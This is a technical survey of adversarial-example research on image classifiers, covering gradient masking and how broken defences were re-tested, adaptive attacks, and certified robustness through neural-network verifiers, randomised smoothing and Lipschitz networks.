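*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training two networks of the same shape, the second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before applying softmax. After training, the developer sets T back to 1. Because training divided the logits by 100, the network has learned to make them about 100 times larger, which is large enough for cross-entropy gradients to round to zero. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and said this was why attacks failed. They were right about the cause, but the failed attacks did not mean that the network had become robust.

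Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, which doesn't change the network's answers. With two other small changes, this raised the success rate of an existing attack on MNIST from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack altered 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack to the distilled network, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

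The original evidence had looked strong partly because a higher temperature T seemed to give more protection. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment, the old attack's success again fell rapidly as T rose. But with their own ℓ2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the perturbation needed was −0.05, or practically none. Raising the temperature had only made the old attack less effective. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and this remained unexplained.

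### Nine defences from one conference

Nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues then tested all nine and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

| Defence | Method | Source of masking | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | Broken | 0% |
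| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | Broken | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Broken and random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
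| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generator network | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made against an earlier network | None | 15% |

The rows differ in data and budget, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Most are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but cascade adversarial training was tested with half that budget, and Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, a much easier task. The developers of the second method said they meant it only as a way of detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence.

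The original test of random resizing used an attack that covered a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy. Its developers dismissed a larger version of the attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over random draws, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The original test of stochastic activation pruning used a single step along a single random gradient. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps defeated it.

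Thermometer encoding also weakened adversarial training. A network that combined the two had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50% at the same perturbation budget. The combined network was trained against a weak attack, so it did not become robust to stronger ones. The original paper's results were already a sign that its white-box attack was weak. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%, despite using far more information about the network.

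Defense-GAN resisted attack best. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. The actual purifier is imprecise enough to alter them, so the researchers had to use BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, after the defence's developer has finalised every detail. Hardly any developers ran one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had withstood such an attack, and circumvented every one. The result shows that the label "adaptive" guarantees little, since many developers had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence. It doesn't measure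 the failure rate of defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different strategies.

One of the thirteen defenses was k-winners-take-all, whose developers masked the gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, and the loss changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of the attack's 100 steps. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

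Even without masked gradients, an attack can fail because its examples have features that a defense detects. *The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously. This exposes examples from PGD, which makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, and from smallest-change attacks, which stop so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced the ordinary image's logits. The detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of these examples, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

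Another defence, a classifier built on generative models, gave such variable answers that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures are now out of date, because language models have become much better at programming since March 2025.

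### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
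5. A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The following results, for an imaginary CIFAR-10 defence, are invented to show all five.

| Attack | Budget (ℓ∞) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 8/255 | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 71% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Unlimited | 20% |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | 44% |
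| 100,000 random perturbations per image | 8/255 | 69% |

The 71% overstates the network's robust accuracy. One step lowered accuracy more than 100 steps did, so the longer search probably got stuck. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, did much better than PGD with full access. Random sampling also beat PGD, so it must have fooled the network on at least 2% of the images where PGD failed. Doubling the budget should have made the search far easier, yet accuracy fell by only one point.

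The 20% accuracy under unlimited distortion is the clearest sign that the attack is failing. With no limit on distortion, an attack can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, and any usable classifier will then stop labeling it a cat. A working attack would reduce accuracy to 0%, so this one fails on a fifth of the images for reasons unrelated to robustness. The table shows only that robust accuracy is at most 44%.

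Real results are often less clear-cut. Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks even on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which has held up well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it that need little computation. If a black-box attack beats the white-box attack by two points, that is reason to run a longer white-box search, but if the gap is 27 points, as in the invented table, the white-box result is worthless.

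Masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers that read marks on ballots. Ordinary training made them so confident that two had zero gradients. On a third, Auto-PGD's success did not rise steadily with the budget. The cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and a modified logit-ratio loss overcame it.

### Defences that pass the checklist

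Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list of five signs might be incomplete, but some developers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Its developers had reported none of the signs. The figures below are for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet labels, with a budget of 4/255.

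| Network | Unaltered | PGD | PGD with 25 averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | Not needed |
| With noise | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Averaging the gradients shows that the noise removed six points of robustness, although under plain PGD it seems to add almost ten. Popovic and colleagues tried 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise, and in every one the noisy network did worse than its noise-free counterpart when the attack averaged gradients.

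Their counterexample involves randomness, so a tester at least knows where to look. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found severe masking in a network with no random or broken parts. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before a finished classifier. The front end has a skip connection, which carries the image straight to its output. Engineers normally use such connections to help gradients flow. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, in tiny steps and for at most one pass through the data. They also built an ensemble of three such models that picks one at random for each query.

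| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Classifier alone | With front end | Random ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD that ignores the front end's gradient | Not needed | 0% | 3% |

These are accuracies on 500 images, with margins of error of up to five points. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left the single model with the front end at 75% accuracy. The attack in the last row is a form of BPDA. The front end returns almost the same image it receives, so the attack can use the classifier's gradient directly.

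On the single model, the contrast between the PGD and Square Attack results reveals the masking. This contrast is hard to see on the ensemble, because Square Attack relies on consistent outputs to determine whether a change has helped. When Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble on adversarially trained classifiers, its accuracy was 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, and Square Attack lowered this only to 90.8%. The best network on the main public leaderboard at the time scored 71.1%. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. Models with front ends still showed one warning sign, since their accuracy stayed above zero even at the largest possible perturbation budget.

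### Planting adversarial examples

Medical laboratories check a test by running it on a sample known to contain the disease, which they call a positive control. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised the equivalent for attacks. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points around the image, some well within the budget and some exactly at its limit.
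2. Run them through the network up to its last layer, leaving everything before that layer unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the outer points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-label network.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example for the image, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random sampling with about as many queries as the attack uses. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often, the planted examples were too easy to find.

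The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. For one defence, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the network changed as the attack ran. Fixing this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another evaluation had left out the defence's detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% on the test and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

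Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, random sampling found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make them any harder to find. In the other, the attack pushed images away from the network's answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot catch this error because its two-label network classifies every image correctly before the attack. Passing therefore rules out only one explanation for a failed attack.

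### Auditing the attack code

Two programs with the same attack's name can give very different results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They combined the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image into a best-known result, then scored each attack by how close it came:

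optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, A* is the same area for the best-known result, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known result reaches 0% accuracy. Suppose the best-known distances for four correctly classified images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Then ε₀ is 0.09, and A* is the average distance, 0.0425. An attack that finds distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.09 has an area of 0.05 and scores (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.09 − 0.0425) = 84%.

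On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the popular library ART scored about 26%. ART's version restarted five times by default and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. It might have done much better with a higher limit, so the ranking applies to attacks under tight limits. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget, the original code scored only 39.1%, while another library's version, which used the logit-ratio loss by default, scored 97%. The researchers also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. No attack scored 100%, which is another reason to run several.

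Researchers who re-test a defence can also make mistakes. After researchers attacked the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* disputed how they had implemented the attack. There is less doubt that the defence's first evaluation was weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which make plain gradient descent unlikely to succeed, and that two existing tests would have exposed the problem.

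### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Some newer defences compress and rebuild an image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) re-tested several of these. A defence based on a compression model called Hyperprior did well when the attack computed gradients through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Models that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks, so gradient masking does not seem to be the main reason for their robustness. However, at a budget of 16/255, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than attacks using the true one, which suggests some masking at that budget.

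Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs training data, such as pictures of faces, from a trained network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had tested their defences against fixed attacks with fixed settings, and that simple adaptive changes let the attacks recover substantially more private information.

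### The order of the checks

A reviewer should start with the checks that take the least effort and can show that an attack is not a valid test. If the attack fails a check, the reviewer should fix the attack and repeat the earlier checks before continuing.

1. Read the defence's code and the threat model. Mark every step that rounds, adds randomness or repeats a computation. Confirm that the network stays fixed during the attack and that the attack uses the correct labels.
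2. Run the attack on a few hundred images with no limit on distortion. Accuracy should reach 0%.
3. Plot accuracy against the budget, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. More budget should never help the defence.
4. Compare the result with a one-step attack, random sampling, Square Attack and examples transferred from a similar network. If any of them fools the network on many images that survived the main attack, suspect masking.
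5. If the defence uses randomness, average the gradients, and increase the number of draws until the result settles. Do this even if none of the five warning signs has appeared.
6. Plant adversarial examples and check that the attack finds at least 95% of them, well ahead of random sampling.
7. Run AutoAttack from a well-tested implementation, then write an attack for this defence in particular. Begin by removing each step marked in the first check, or replacing it with a stand-in on the backward pass.
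8. Confirm that every adversarial example lies within the budget and fools the complete defence. Count an image as correctly classified only if it survived every attack, and report the resulting accuracy as an upper estimate.

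## Proving that no small change alters the answer

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no perturbation in a stated set changes the network's answer. For an image whose correct label is y, the proof must show that the classifier's logit zᵧ stays above every other logit for every perturbation in the set. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs.

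Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no small change alters the answer. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the verifier may fail to find a proof that exists. An attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 unaltered images, an attack changes its answer on 20 more, and a verifier certifies 55. Robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 70%, and the other 15 images are undecided. A better attack or verifier could narrow this range.

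A certificate covers only its own perturbation set, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes up to 2/255 says nothing about changes of 3/255.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest verifiers work out a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs that answers "yes" when this output is positive:

output = 0.3 − relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁)

The function relu, which many networks apply between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The input is (0.5, 0.5) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ can each lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

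1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each relu term therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Because the lower bound of −0.1 is negative, the intervals don't prove that the answer stays "yes". But the two relu terms add up to the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is never more than 0.2, so the true minimum is 0.1 and the answer is always "yes". The interval bound is too low because it is calculated as if the two terms were independent. The output could reach −0.1 only if x₁ exceeded x₂ by 0.2 and x₂ also exceeded x₁ by 0.2, which is impossible.

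Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the true minimum. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second relu term is zero, so the output is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is zero and the bound is again 0.1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so together they prove that the output is always at least 0.1.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a bare number. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

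αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the relu curve. In the example l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, which makes the upper line 0.5z + 0.1. The two relu terms then add up to at most

0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The inputs cancel, so the output is at least 0.1. This bound is exact, and finding it requires no splitting. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until the bound depends only on the inputs. Finding the minimum is then as easy as attacking a linear classifier.

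Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. For example, relu(z) − 0.5z is never negative. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1, while a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to look for the best slopes. If the search goes poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid.

### Splitting until every case is settled

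Linear bounds can still fail. With the same inputs, consider

output = 0.25 − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

The output's true minimum is 0.05, but linear bounds only guarantee that it is at least −0.05. A verifier can again split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ < x₂, the second relu term is zero and the output is at least 0.05. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the linear bound is still −0.05, so the verifier splits that case on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output equals 1.25 − 2x₁ if x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, and 0.25 − x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Both expressions are at least 0.05, so the proof is complete with three cases.

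This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each case, marks the cases with a positive bound as proved, and splits the others. If it finds an input that the network gets wrong, it stops and reports a counterexample. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network, so it is a complete method. Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete because they may produce neither.

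There are two other well-known complete methods. Reluplex, from 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, the standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It lets some relu conditions fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a relu into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Mixed-integer programming gives each relu a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For y = relu(z), with z between l and u, the constraints are

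y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest margin between the right label and the others. Narrower ranges from l to u make the problem easier to solve, so good linear bounds help here too.

Results on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, show how much splitting adds. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 186 questions about these networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Of these questions, 139 have a proof and 47 have a counterexample. A baseline tool that used α-CROWN without splitting found 54 of the proofs. Three tools settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The original checks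 had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A good verifier avoids checking most of these, but probably no method is fast on every network, because exact verification is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

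One member of that family, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A small relu network can represent this problem, with true as 1 and false as 0. The term relu(c − a − b) is then 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output adds up the terms for all the conditions, so it is zero exactly when they all hold. Because the inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, a second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A complete verifier that can decide whether both outputs can be zero at once can therefore solve the 3-SAT problem.

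The 2026 competition used networks of this kind, with up to 100 inputs, to check verifiers against known answers. Four tools solved all 100 problems. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of problems. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

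| Networks in 2026 | Weights | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed changes to only a single pixel, while the transformer questions allowed every value to change by 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer questions and left out any that simple linear bounds could easily answer. The VGG-16 questions date from 2022, so the largest network was no larger than it had been four years earlier.

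### Limiting how fast the output can change

A developer can also design a network so that certificates need almost no computation. Suppose that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d never changes the score f(x) by more than K·d, where K is called a Lipschitz bound. The score then cannot reach zero within a distance of |f(x)| / K, so that distance is a certified radius. For the linear score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, K is √14 ≈ 3.74, and an input with a score of 0.1 has a certified radius of 0.1 / √14 ≈ 0.027, which is exactly its distance to the boundary. With several labels, a radius is computed for each wrong label, and the smallest is the certified radius.

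For a deep network, multiplying the layers' individual bounds gives a valid K, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if no input is stretched by all ten. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore keep every layer's bound at 1 in *LipNeXt*. They use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances, and replace the usual image filters with shifts of one position, which also preserve distances. This let them train networks with up to two billion weights. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such networks need only a single forward pass to provide a certificate. However, a developer has to build the network this way from the start.

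### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it treats the classifier as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier f and define a new classifier g, whose answer is the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest

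The noise has standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to g, not to f, which may be as fragile as any other network.

Suppose f labels at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", with p above one half. If the input moves by δ, the bell curve of noisy copies moves with it, and g still outputs "cat" if f labels more than half of the new copies as "cat". To prove that the output doesn't change, we need to bound how far the share of "cat" can fall.

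1. The only known fact about f is that its "cat" region contains at least a fraction p of the noise around x.
2. Of all such regions, the one that loses most when the centre moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and lies on the side that the input is moving away from.
3. For the region to contain a fraction p of the noise, that boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.
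4. After the move, the boundary is closer by the length of δ. The share of "cat" is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ).
5. This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If the input moves by 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies still get the label "cat", and the guarantee runs out only when that share could reach 50%. A more general formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of every other label:

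R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier would be a counterexample.

Random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it can support a guarantee here because g is defined as an average over random noise. A tester estimates p by sampling, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p. For each image, they had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g's answer could change. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the confidence bound stays just below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

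On a single graphics card, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At those rates, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours, and certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take two months. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for only 1%. An attacker could make this happen much more often by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

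More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. Later versions remove the noise before classifying, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, as the most effective way to remove it. The cleaned-up images still differ from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging of these differences, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

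### Certified accuracies

The table gives some of the strongest certified results. The smoothing figures are from 2019, so they understate what newer smoothing methods can do.

| Data | Norm and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified training, α,β-CROWN | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training, α,β-CROWN | 57.2% | 35.5% |
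| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified training includes interval bounds in the training loss to make the finished network easier to verify. In the ℓ∞ results reported by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255 it ran out of time on only 1.34% of images, so this network's robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. The best network on the main public leaderboard in 2024 scored 71.1% against attacks at the same perturbation size. The verifier left too few images undecided to explain the difference. Either training a network to be easy to verify makes it much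 less robust than adversarial training does, or the leaderboard score is far too high. The first explanation is more likely, because many attempts to lower such scores have failed.

At 2/255, the verifier's time limit matters more. A wider version of the network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, so the network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The upper limit for the narrower network is 72.6%, so the wider one may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. Across six networks, the unfinished attempts alone used about 35 days of computation.

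An exact comparison is harder for ℓ2 changes, because attack-based tests on CIFAR-10 usually use a budget of 0.5, slightly above the largest in the table. Cohen and colleagues did, however, use DeepFool to attack an ordinary network with the same design as their base classifier. At those budgets, the smoothed network's certified accuracy, a lower bound on its robust accuracy, was well above the ordinary network's accuracy under attack, an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

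The ℓ2 results on ImageNet guarantee little under the usual ℓ∞ test. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects against changes of up to 0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013 in every value. That is about a third of one brightness step, while the usual ℓ∞ test allows changes of up to four steps.

Some older certified accuracies also overstate the share of new images that would receive a certificate, although each individual certificate is still valid. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared networks whose training settings had been tuned on the CIFAR-10 test images with networks tuned on separate images. Tuning on the test images almost always gave better scores, and the paper concludes that earlier results at 8/255 were "substantially inflated".

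### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a mistake in it can produce a false proof. Such mistakes are hard to notice when no other verifier can solve the same problem and check the result. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

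Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test with known answers. They trained small networks to give the wrong answer at a randomly chosen point near the edge of each perturbation set, and used adversarial training to make the networks right at the other points that attacks tried. They kept only the planted errors that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. An attack-based test would have counted all of these inputs as robust. In two networks they examined, the planted errors were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, although the perturbation budgets were 0.2 and 0.5.

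Three of the four verifiers they tested "proved" that some of these counterexamples did not exist:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | Wrong assumption in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | The same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units, two vision transformers | Unknown, possibly its link to an outside solver |

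The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on a library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Because the two verifiers shared this code, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. A tester who wants to confirm a certificate needs a second verifier with independent code.

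The 2026 competition gave 10 points for a right result and deducted 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one result marked wrong, on a set of SoundnessBench problems, and NeuralSAT had 94. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. But the competition can still miss errors. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Nobody could contradict Marabou's results in 2023 either.

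Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while the network runs with limited precision. An output very close to the boundary can therefore have a different sign on another machine. The organisers now check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. If an output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, they accept the counterexample but do not use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. In the long run, they want every verifier to output proofs that a separate program can check.

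## Comparing models and reading robustness scores

The highest scores in attack-based tests belong to networks that have had adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images, while adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep it low even after the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y) ]

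The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget search that a tester runs, so the developer has to attack the network at every step of training. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for this. One step of their CIFAR-10 training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Start from a random point within 8/255 of each image and run seven steps of PGD against the current network.
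3. Keep the altered images fixed and compute how their loss depends on each weight.
4. Adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Then make new adversarial examples for the next batch.

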